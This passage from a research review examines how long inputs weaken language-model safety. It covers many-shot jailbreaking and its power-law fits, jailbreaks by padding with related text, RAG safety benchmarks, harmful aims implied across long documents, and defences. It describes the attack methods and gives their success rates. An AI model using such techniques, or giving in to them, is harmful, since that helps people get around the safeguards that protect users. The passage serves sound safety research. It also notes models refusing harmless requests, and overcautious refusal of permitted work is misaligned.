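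GPT-4o's general ability probably fell much less at these lengths. It lost little in Du and colleagues' tests with blank space, which were about four times as long as the average case here. This is suggestive, but blank space is much easier to ignore than a web document, and the results come from two different studies. The comparison also doesn't cover the smaller open models.

When Lu and colleagues added the stronger of two existing prompts that tell a model to put safety first, GPT-4o's score on long inputs rose from 40.4% to 95.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 13.4% to 84.4%. Their scores on short inputs rose to 97.9% and 96.2%. Both models could evidently still recognise most of the harmful instructions in a long input, and a reminder was enough to make them respond safely. The prompts may also have made them refuse harmless requests, but the benchmark cannot detect that because every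 instruction in it is meant to be risky.

### What multiple-choice answers can reveal

*LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the multiple-choice test that gives confusion and compliance separate answer options. It has about 1,200 questions in ten tasks. Some tasks use crime novels or long runs of harmful dialogue. In others, the researchers insert a harmful statement into an ordinary document or put a loaded question after a harmless one. They report an average length of 41,889 words, but the ten task lengths they list average about 33,000 words, or roughly 44,000 tokens, so the published figure may be a count of tokens.

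Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the safe response 62% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 55% and Llama 3.1 70B about half the time. The other seven models scored between 27% and 47%. These scores can't show whether safety declines as context grows, because the questions have no short version for comparison. The researchers also compared their ranking with a safety leaderboard for short prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first on that leaderboard and sixth on their test. But a different company ran the leaderboard with different questions, so the difference in rank may have nothing to do with length.

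The format works best in a task modelled on the needle-in-a-haystack test, where the needle is a hateful claim and the model has to answer a question about it. The model can give an irrelevant or invented answer, report that the document has no such information, repeat the claim, or point out the claim and reject it. The published scores combine the first two of these four responses, so they distinguish only three outcomes.

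| Model | Missed the claim or misunderstood | Repeated the claim | Rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 1% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 15% | 65% |

Huang and colleagues count only the last column as safe, and by that measure Llama 3.1 8B is safe twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo. If the same responses are counted as safe whenever they do no harm, GPT-4 Turbo is safe 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 85%.

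The commercial models' high scores in the first column look like they come from failures of retrieval. To check, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the ordinary needle test with a harmless sentence recommending something to do in San Francisco, then with a version that recommended a crime. The model found the harmless sentence reliably but was much more likely to report that the harmful one was missing. This comparison is close to a matched benign control, and it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo could find the harmful text but did not report it. The researchers conclude that models tend to ignore harmful content. A reluctance to repeat that content would produce the same result, and would be a clumsy effect of safety training.

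In most of the other tasks, the options separate unsafe answers from failures to do the task less clearly than they appear to. The paper reports a "harm awareness" score, the share of responses choosing either of the top two options. For the crime novels, a low score could mean that a model failed to follow the instruction or that it gave a plain harmful answer, since those are the bottom two options. Another task attaches a textbook chapter to medical exam questions and counts a wrong answer as unsafe. GLM-4 9B scored 1% on it, though guessing between the two options would give about 50%. The model had probably failed to answer in the required format, since the researchers assigned the worst option to any response they could not match to an option.

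Confusion therefore lowers a model's safety score here but raises it under Fu and colleagues' scoring. The two methods could show opposite trends in safety even when the same model loses track of the same long document.

The format always includes a safe answer, so it is better suited to finding out why a model fails than how often it would cause harm.

Huang and colleagues also ran one experiment that changed only the context length. They put irrelevant text in front of questions from SafetyBench, a short multiple-choice safety test, and Llama 2 7B's scores fell significantly as the text grew. But they had stretched that model's context window to 16,000 tokens, four times its original size, which may well have hurt its ability to answer questions of any kind. Testing harmless questions with the same padding would have shown whether it did.

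### Harmless text that makes models look safer

More recent work appears to show the opposite. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that this made models less safe even when the retrieved documents were safe. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with safe ones, an increase of 7.6 percentage points to about 26 times the original rate. Adding more documents tended to make models more vulnerable.

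*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more tightly. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, Wikipedia documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were least safe when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe responses about as often as they did with no documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen2.5 7B clearly more often.

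The random documents made every model safer than it was with no documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone is not enough to make these models unsafe. Their own analysis of refusals suggests a less reassuring reading, because many models given random documents declined on the grounds that the documents lacked the information, not that the request was harmful. Gemma 3 12B gave the correct harmful answer 25.7% of the time without documents and only 2.0% with random ones. Presumably it could still produce the other answers but had begun to answer only from the documents.

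The same models also answered harmless questions, so this is one of the few safety benchmarks that measure capability. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Harmless, no documents | Harmless, answer supplied | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% |
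| Ministral 3 8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% |

Supplying the answer raised accuracy on both harmful and harmless questions, so at least part of the rise in harmful answers came from greater ability. Ministral answered harmful questions about as accurately as harmless ones, while Llama and Phi answered harmful questions less than half as often as harmless ones. The harmless questions come from a separate benchmark and may be harder or easier, so these results are more useful for comparing models than for measuring refusal. The study also did not pair harmless questions with random documents, a control needed to interpret its most surprising result. It compares kinds of context without systematically varying length, so it cannot show how fast safety or capability declines as context grows.

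The disagreement with An, Zhang and Dredze may stem from different definitions of a safe document. An encyclopedia article on explosives can pass a safety check and still answer a dangerous question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser would group that article with the documents that contain the answer.

### Two scores from the same long input

Only one of these newer benchmarks gives two scores for the same contexts at a series of lengths. In *Long Context, Less Focus*, Gu (2026) generated long descriptions of fictional users and scattered personal data through them. One question asked which of five responses best suited the user, and the others tested privacy. The table shows results for the four models that have both scores at 1,000 and 128,000 tokens.

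| Model | Personalisation | Privacy | Larger fall in points | Larger fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% to 49.0% | 63.2% to 53.8% | Personalisation | Personalisation |
| Mistral 123B | 51.6% to 37.4% | 57.9% to 47.7% | Personalisation | Personalisation |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.4% to 38.1% | 57.3% to 49.3% | Personalisation | Personalisation |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% to 8.4% | 60.4% to 29.9% | Privacy | Personalisation |

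These results do not show that safety declines more slowly than capability, because both columns measure ability. The privacy questions require a model to count the phone numbers in a text, for instance, and its accuracy does not indicate whether it would disclose them. The personalisation scores are also imprecise. With 156 questions at 128,000 tokens, each score could be off by about 8 points in either direction.

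Detecting harmful text is closer to safety, since a model is unlikely to reject harmful text it fails to detect. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in all. As the lists grew, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. Llama 3 8B still flagged roughly the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones.

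This is a simple case of dilution, at only a few thousand tokens. But the models might have been just as bad at picking out harmless sentences, such as ones about football, and the study didn't test this. *LongGuard* (2026) extends this kind of test to guardrails, the separate classifiers that label inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Among the recent studies of models' own refusals, Fu et al. and Hadeliya et al. come closest to a fair comparison because they include harmless controls.

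## How does jailbreak success grow with the length of the input?

The effect of input length on jailbreak success depends on what the extra text contains. If it contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, success usually rises with the number of examples, and a short formula fits the increase well. When the extra text is harmless, success has risen steeply in some small models, barely in others, and fallen slightly in one. Few of these studies tested capability on comparable inputs, and the paper that most plainly claims safety declines faster than capability is not one of them.

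### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models can pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt without retraining, which is called in-context learning. For example, a few sample translations lead a model to translate the next sentence. Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that the same ability can undo refusals. They filled prompts with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and measured how the model responded to a new one. The method had only just become practical, because earlier context windows of 4,000 tokens had little room for examples.

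The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful response in each of four categories.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

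The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. With eight examples or fewer, the model looked almost perfectly safe, so a test that stopped there would have missed the problem. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B were also vulnerable. On yes/no questions about psychopathic traits, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time after about 128 examples.

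These rates are closer to non-refusal rates than to attack success rates. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 to classify responses as refusals or potentially harmful answers, and it was about 98% accurate on 2,000 hand-labelled cases. It did not check whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

### The power law

A success rate near zero carries little information, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability *P* that the model assigned to one particular harmful response. They reported it as a negative log-likelihood, *L* = −ln *P*. A probability of 1% gives 4.6, a probability of 50% gives 0.7, and certainty gives 0, so a lower value means weaker safety. The average over many requests followed a power law:

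*L* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *K* is the floor that *L* approaches as *n* grows. *C* is the height of the curve above that floor at *n* = 1. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the height above the floor by 2⁻ᵅ, so a larger exponent *α* means a faster fall. If *K* is zero, then ln *L* = ln *C* − *α* ln *n*, which is a straight line in ln *n* with intercept ln *C* and slope −*α*.

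In an invented case, a yes/no question has *C* = 4, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With one example, *L* is 4 and the probability of the harmful answer is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. With 16 examples, *L* is 4 divided by the square root of 16, which is 1, and the probability is 37%. With 256 examples, *L* is 0.25 and the probability is 78%.

*L* is less closely tied to actual harm for longer responses. A model could word a harmful answer in so many ways that any one wording has a tiny probability, and *L* runs into the hundreds. *L* can also fall because the examples have taught the model the style of the expected answer, so some of the measured decline would appear even in a model with no safety training.

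It is less clear why a power law appears at all. Anil and colleagues offer a toy model in which part of the network averages a signal over all *n* examples. The random error in this average has a variance proportional to 1/*n*. Positive and negative errors cancel to a first approximation, leaving a term that shrinks as 1/*n*, so the expected success rate approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. They did not test whether real models work this way.

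### Harmless learning improves too

Anil and colleagues ran the same measurement on six sets of harmless questions covering logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the expected answer again followed power laws. More examples made the model better at harmless tasks, just as they made harmful responses more likely.

In this setting, capability rises while safety falls, so the safety gap is positive on every scale. But the results on harmless tasks came from the base model underlying Claude 2.0, before its safety training, and the results on harmful tasks came mostly from finished models. The comparison also covers only tasks that examples help with, and doesn't test whether the model could still find a fact in the same 70,000 tokens.

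In-context learning was also the ability that held up best in Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ATLAS tests, so a long prompt full of examples could still influence a model at lengths where the model has become unreliable at other tasks.

More capable models may be more vulnerable to these jailbreaks. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples to reach the same success rate. But in an older family of models, a formula with the same slope for every size fitted the results on truthfulness questions and school mathematics.

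### Why a better starting point only delays failure

Ordinary safety training raised the intercept of the curve, so the model was safer with few examples, but it did not flatten the slope. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning again raised the intercept without flattening the slope, and neither noticeably raised the floor *K*.

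The next table extends the invented case to two versions of the model, one with twice the starting height *C* and one with a flatter slope.

| Examples | Original (*C* = 4, *α* = 0.5) | Higher start (*C* = 8, *α* = 0.5) | Flatter slope (*C* = 4, *α* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 7.1% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 14% |

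With one example, the model with the higher start looks far safer than the other two. With 64 examples, it is exactly as safe as the original was with 16. When *K* is zero, reaching a given *L* takes (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*) examples, so doubling *C* multiplies that number by 2^(1/*α*), which is 4 here. The model with the flatter slope starts no safer than the original but still gives the safe answer 86% of the time at 1,024 examples.

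How much it helps to delay a jailbreak depends on how long inputs can get. While context windows were growing 30-fold a year, a defense that made the attack need four times as much input would have held for about five months. Now that windows have settled near one million tokens, a defense that pushes failure well past that length could be enough. Anil and colleagues accept this for models with bounded windows, but warn that combining the attack with another jailbreak can reduce the required length again. Their longest prompts would fill only about 7% of a million-token window.

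A simple warning worked much better than retraining. When Anil and colleagues added text cautioning Claude 2.0 about jailbreaks, the success rate of jailbreaks with 205 examples fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals only reduced it to 54%. Lu and colleagues' safety prompts had a similar effect. Anil and colleagues did not determine how much the warning would reduce performance on harmless tasks.

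### A theory of the curve

The later paper *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) explains the curve with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. In this account, a model behaves as if it were working out what kind of text it is continuing. Safety training gives harmful compliance low starting odds, and each harmful example multiplies those odds.

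Suppose the starting odds are one to a million and each example doubles them. The odds are even after 20 examples, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If further safety training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to one to a billion, only ten more examples make up the difference. In this simple version, safety training delays a jailbreak by even fewer examples than it does under the power law.

Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Tuning lowered the estimated starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples that probability still approached its maximum. They conclude that tuning did not make harmful behaviour harder to learn from examples.

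That conclusion relies on a formula that fits no better than the alternatives. Across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The researchers do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. They also found that, in tiny models trained on artificial text, enough fine-tuning could suppress the unwanted patterns themselves as well as their starting odds, although larger models needed more fine-tuning.

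Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, add diminishing returns, so that each new example counts for less than the one before:

log-odds of the harmful answer = *b* + *γNᵝ*

*N* is the number of examples, *b* is the starting log-odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *β* is less than 1. With invented values of *b* = −6, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the probability of the harmful answer is 2% after four examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Most of the increase in percentage points comes between 16 and 64 examples, although the log-odds rise gradually. Researchers who tested only four and 16 examples would therefore find the model fairly safe, but would find a collapse in safety if they tested 16 and 64.

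The formula predicts that the harmful answer becomes the more likely one at *N* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/*β*), which is 36 here. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples, using yes/no questions about five personas, some malicious and some only bleak. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.97. But the predictions were for new strengths of an intervention that shifts *b* by changing the model's internal activations. They did not use short prompts to forecast behavior on long ones, which is the forecast a developer would most want.

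*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), applies similar reasoning to newer models that accept images as well as text. In both leading commercial models tested, text attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples increased.

| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 29% | 38% |
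| 8 | 36% | 40% |
| 12 | 47% | 51% |

The weakness therefore persisted beyond the models of 2023, although these figures are not directly comparable with those for Claude 2.0. The attack also altered the inputs, which helps explain why some succeeded without any examples. A dozen examples make a short prompt, so the study provides little evidence about long contexts.

In the simplest form of this theory, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds of harmful behaviour. The GPT-5.4 results look more like diminishing returns. The first four examples added about 1.2 to the log-odds of success, the next four added 0.3 and the last four added 0.5.

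### Training that flattens the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that fine-tuning can change how steeply jailbreak success rises with input length, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the 2024 results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed many-shot attacks ending in a safe response with ordinary conversations and number patterns.

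Across four test sets, the training made the slope much flatter and often removed it. On a set where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. The trained model almost never complied when it wrote full responses to prompts with the maximum number of examples, usually 48.

Capability tests on the same model were mostly reassuring. The trained model did as well as the original on a harmless task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt, with up to 64 examples. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a general conversation test, compared with 7.85 before training, a difference small enough to be chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. The only clear decline was in long everyday conversations, where a judge running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's response 53% of the time and the trained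 model's 22%.

This is good evidence that a model can resist harmful examples without losing in-context learning, but weaker evidence about long inputs. Ackerman and Panickssery worked within 8,192 tokens, although other researchers have run the same model at 128,000. Their longest test prompts also had about as many examples as their training prompts, whereas Anil and colleagues tested with up to three times the number used in training. The flat slope may not continue beyond the lengths used in training. On one test set some slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would start to work again at about 32,000 tokens.

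They think their result differs from the earlier one partly because their training data included attacks written in unfamiliar conversation formats. They also suspect that the small model was bad at reading those formats, which would make some of the defences look stronger than they are. Repeating the experiment on a large model with a long context window would be much more informative.

Defences can also work without retraining. Zhang and colleagues used a separate detector to estimate how risky each input was, and added harmless examples only when the risk was uncertain. On text attacks with eight harmful examples, this cut attack success against Qwen3-VL-8B from 53% to 24%, close to the 21% with no examples. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding harmless examples to every input did worse on both measures, with attack success at 36% and a benchmark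 score of 70.3.

### Does length matter more than content?

The smooth curves from 2024 do not appear in every test. Shah and colleagues ran many-shot jailbreaking on four newer models as a baseline for their own method. Compared with sending the request alone, it roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardly changed it on Qwen2.5 7B, and lowered it from 58% to 12.5% on Mistral 7B.

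Adding examples also adds tokens, so the original experiments could not separate their effects. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, testing 50 clearly harmful requests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They built three sets of examples that each filled 128,000 tokens. The sets had 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, with about 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens per example.

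Jailbreak success followed the number of tokens more closely than the number of examples, and it rose sharply near the full length. Harmless questions and answers led to about as many successful attacks as harmful ones, and to more in the Llama models. Meaningless filler text also weakened safety.

But success typically had an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues link the fall to models' general tendency to perform worse on long inputs. That is plausible, but they did not run a harmless task at the same lengths to confirm it.

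The main runs also included an instruction hostile to the models' safety training, so they don't isolate the effect of length. The researchers chose that instruction because it showed the rise, fall and rebound most clearly. With a harmless instruction, the models largely resisted, and jailbreak success rose mainly near the maximum length. Those runs are a cleaner test of length, and they suggest that the models are vulnerable over a much narrower range of lengths.

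Even there, the choice of requests exaggerates the trend somewhat. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that the models they screened had refused when given the harmless instruction and no examples. Success under that instruction therefore started at or near zero, and random variation could only push it up. Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points of the success rate.

The rise near the maximum length is still striking, because models often perform worse there. Arora and colleagues discarded results from the last 10% of each model's window for that reason. If Kim and colleagues' models were also becoming less capable, their refusals must have weakened enough to outweigh the loss of ability.

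The finding that content hardly matters conflicts with results from Zhang and colleagues, who kept the number of examples at eight and varied how many were harmful. The attack success rate on text for GPT-5.4 was 12% when two of the eight examples were harmful and 36% when all eight were, compared with 11% with no examples. The harmless examples may have encouraged refusals, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

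Safety training may explain part of the disagreement. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful responses after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the theory predicts. After tuning, it resisted harmful examples better but became more vulnerable after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. That training may have made the model more resistant to harmful examples without making it safer in long contexts generally.

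### The claim that safety falls far faster

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* makes the boldest claim in this literature, that a model's refusals drop as context grows, "far outpacing any corresponding drop in its general capabilities". Shah and colleagues used 80 requests from HarmBench and added harmless text on the same subject as each request. The table shows the attack success rates and their change on two scales.

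| Model | Request alone | With long related text | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | +35.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | +18.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +6 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | −3.5 | −0.1 |

The rise on Llama is far too large to be chance, and the rise on Qwen probably isn't chance either. Gemini's rise is about five requests out of 80 and Mistral's fall is about three, so neither is firm evidence of a change.

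The argument for the claim is that non-refusal rates rose, so safety was failing, while attack success also rose on three models, so those models must still have been able to do the harmful task. Shah and colleagues add that the non-refusal rate was always higher than the attack success rate, and they take this as confirmation that safety fails first.

But the non-refusal rate includes every successful attack, so it would be higher than the success rate in any case, and their order doesn't show which behaviour declined first. The paper also describes a widening gap between the two rates as the main danger of its method. A wider gap means the model accepted more requests without fulfilling them, which is more likely a sign of weakening ability.

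The Llama result does support a narrower version of the claim. Attack success rose about 2.5-fold, from 24% to 59%, so unless the model got better at the requests it attempted, its non-refusal rate must have risen at least as much. Its ability would have fallen most if it had completed every request it attempted without the added text and refused nothing with it. In that case, its completion rate on attempted requests would have fallen 41 points, from 100% to 59%, and its refusal rate 76 points, from 76% to zero. So either refusals fell by more points than completion did, or the added text made the model better at the harmful tasks.

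Related text could help a model answer, even though Shah and colleagues designed their text not to contain the answer. This probably accounts for only part of the rise, because documents on the right topic but without the answer seldom made models much less safe in tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser.

The Mistral result suggests the opposite. Its non-refusal rate kept rising while its attack success rate fell slightly, so it must have completed a smaller share of the requests it attempted. Shah and colleagues draw the same conclusion and attribute the drop to weaker capability in long contexts. If, to take invented numbers, its refusal rate fell from 30% to 15%, its completion rate would have fallen from 83% to 64%. Safety would then have declined faster relative to its starting value, losing half of it while capability lost about a quarter, but capability would have declined faster in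 percentage points, 19 against 15.

These results don't measure general capability, because the paper reports no separate harmless task. Llama 3.1 8B's abilities may have declined too, since the same model lost a good deal of accuracy in Du and colleagues' padding tests, although those used different tasks and padding.

The kind of text added may also affect attack success. When Shah and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B unrelated web-page code instead of related text, attack success rose much less. But Lu and colleagues had found that the kind of text made little difference to the same model, and Kim and colleagues had found that even meaningless filler made it less safe. The studies used different filler, requests and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. The missing experiment would place the same related text around harmless requests of similar difficulty,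 using the same four models and lengths.

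## What happens when the harmful aim must be inferred?

Leading models rarely fulfil a harmful request stated outright in a long text, but they do so more than half the time when they must infer the same aim from information scattered through the text. Fu and colleagues found this across 15 models, and also tested three of the models on harmless aims in the same form and at the same lengths. Their results mostly support the claim that safety declines faster than capability, but most of the safety weakness was present before they added any text.

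### Stated and implied requests

The researchers took the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and prepared four versions of each. One version states the request outright. The other three imply it and differ in how much the model has to infer. The same neutral question follows every version, so the question doesn't reveal the aim. Each model received every version three times: once without filler, and once each among unrelated books at total lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, for a total of 1,200 inputs per model. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

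The table shows the average safety rate across all 15.

| Context length | Stated requests | Implied requests | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 99.9% | 55.6% | 44.4 (40.4 to 48.4) |
| 16,000 tokens | 95.9% | 43.2% | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.0) |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5% | 41.9% | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.1) |

With no filler, models were unsafe on 44% of implied requests. The unsafe rate rose by another 14 points at 64,000 tokens, with 12 of those points added by 16,000. So about three-quarters of the final unsafe rate is not due to length. The gap between stated and implied requests widened with length. This widening is probably real, since the first two intervals don't overlap, but Fu and colleagues did not test it directly.

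Whether longer context reduced safety more for implied requests than for stated ones depends on the scale. The rate of safe responses fell by 14 percentage points for implied requests and five for stated requests. But unsafe responses to stated requests rose from about one in a thousand to 55 in a thousand, while unsafe responses to implied requests rose by less than a third. The log-odds of a safe response also fell more for stated requests. Gemini 3 Flash alone produced over half of the unsafe responses to stated requests at 64,000 tokens, so the decline was very small for most models.

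### How early the loss comes

The average hardly changes after 16,000 tokens, but individual models differ widely. Three of the 15 became safer on implied requests as the text grew longer. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were among those whose safety fell most with length. Fu and colleagues tested them at two additional lengths, and the table gives their safety rates on implied requests.

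| Context length | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000 tokens | 77% | 76% |
| 4,000 tokens | 69% | 75% |
| 16,000 tokens | 58% | 67% |
| 64,000 tokens | 40% | 48% |

Each model lost 13 or 14 points over the first thousand tokens. Some of that drop may not be an effect of length, because adding any filler means the model has to tell relevant text from irrelevant text. The later losses are harder to explain that way. Both models kept getting worse up to 64,000 tokens, the longest input in the study, with no sign of levelling off.

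A longer text also puts more distance between the relevant passages. To check whether this distance caused the decline, the researchers kept those passages together while the surrounding text grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Safety still fell by 13 points in the larger model and 9 in the smaller one. For gpt-oss-120b, the position of the relevant information in the document made little difference.

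Most of the follow-up experiments used these two models, which lost 51 and 41 points between no filler and 64,000 tokens. The average loss was 14 points, so the follow-up results reflect a bad case more than a typical one.

### The same task with a harmless aim

As a control, Fu and colleagues wrote harmless requests on subjects related to the harmful ones and prepared them in the same way. They then measured whether the model correctly inferred the harmless aim. Here are the results for gpt-oss-20b, with the three figures in each cell showing results for no filler, 16,000 tokens and 64,000 tokens, in that order.

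| Version | Accuracy on harmless aims | Safety rate on harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 95%, 90%, 75% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Implied, least inference | 100%, 100%, 95% | 91%, 65%, 53% |
| Implied, more inference | 100%, 100%, 100% | 90%, 76%, 51% |
| Implied, most inference | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86%, 59%, 40% |

In the hardest version at 64,000 tokens, the model worked out every harmless aim but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones. Its safety rate had fallen 46 points, while its accuracy hadn't changed.

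By contrast, in the first row, capability declined faster than safety in the same model and experiment. When the text stated the aim outright, accuracy on harmless items fell 20 points, while safety fell one point.

Oddly, the model did worst on the version that states the request outright and leaves nothing to infer. This is possibly because the implied versions supply much of the content of a good answer, while the stated version supplies only an instruction, which the model has to notice among thousands of lines of old books and then follow using its own knowledge. If so, the control for implied requests is quite an easy task.

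Losing track of the stated requests explains little of the model's apparent safety on them. At 64,000 tokens, it fulfilled one of the 100 harmful requests. Even if it was able to carry out only 75 of them, it was still safe on about 99% of those 75.

### How much weight the control can bear

Each safety rate is based on 100 harmful requests. The paper doesn't give the number of harmless items, but all 30 accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 items each. If so, the fall from 95% to 75% on stated items is a change from 19 correct answers to 15, and chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in five. A perfect score on 20 items is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 86%.

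The same control on gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. Accuracy on harmless aims was between 95% and 100% throughout. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b was safe on 37% to 44% of implied requests, depending on the version, and Gemini 3 Flash on 2% to 14%. But these two models were tested with the harmless control only for implied aims, so the contrary row is based on gpt-oss-20b alone. The control for stated aims would have been most useful on Gemini 3 Flash, because its safety rate on stated requests fell from 100% to 55%.

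The next table pools the three models and the three implied versions to give a larger sample. It compares no filler with 64,000 tokens of filler, assuming 20 harmless items in each case.

| Scale | Capability, 99.4% to 98.3% | Safety, 69.1% to 31.3% | Larger decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 1 | 38 | Safety |
| Growth in failures | 3 times | 2.2 times | Capability |
| Log-odds lost | 1.1 | 1.6 | Safety |

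The result is overwhelming in percentage points. The results on the other two scales depend on three wrong answers out of 180, up from one before, so another sample could easily reverse either of them. A harder harmless task, on which models scored perhaps 80% without filler, would have been a much better test.

In a few cases, the harmful requests give a firmer bound on the loss of ability, because a model that fulfils a request must have been able to do it. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled 98 of the 100 requests in the implied version that needed least inference. It could therefore do at least 98% of those tasks, and had lost at most two percentage points of ability since the test without filler. Its safety rate fell from 33% to 2%. This argument relies on the judge scoring the responses correctly, but doesn't require the harmless items to be equally difficult. It works only for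 models that are almost always unsafe.

### What the safety rate counts as safe

Only a score of 5 out of 5 counts as unsafe, so a response that scores 4 counts as safe. Such a response contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly do what the user wanted.

This probably makes the decline look smaller than it is, because the safety rate stays the same if a longer context turns a clean refusal into a response scored 4.

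Two other automated judges gave the same scores as the main one on about 96% to 97% of a sample of responses. The judges saw only the original request and the response, so they didn't have to process the long text. Their agreement shows that the scoring is consistent, but not that 5 is the right threshold, and no human checked the scores.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models could put the information together but failed to apply their safety judgement to the result. The harmless control also leaves a gap in the evidence for this, because a harmless aim never requires a model to notice harm. A model might become worse at noticing harm as the text grows while remaining good at everything the control measures. Asking the model at each length whether the implied aim was harmful would test this. If it answered wrongly at 64,000 tokens, it would have lost an ability, and it would be harder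 to say that safety had declined while capability had not.

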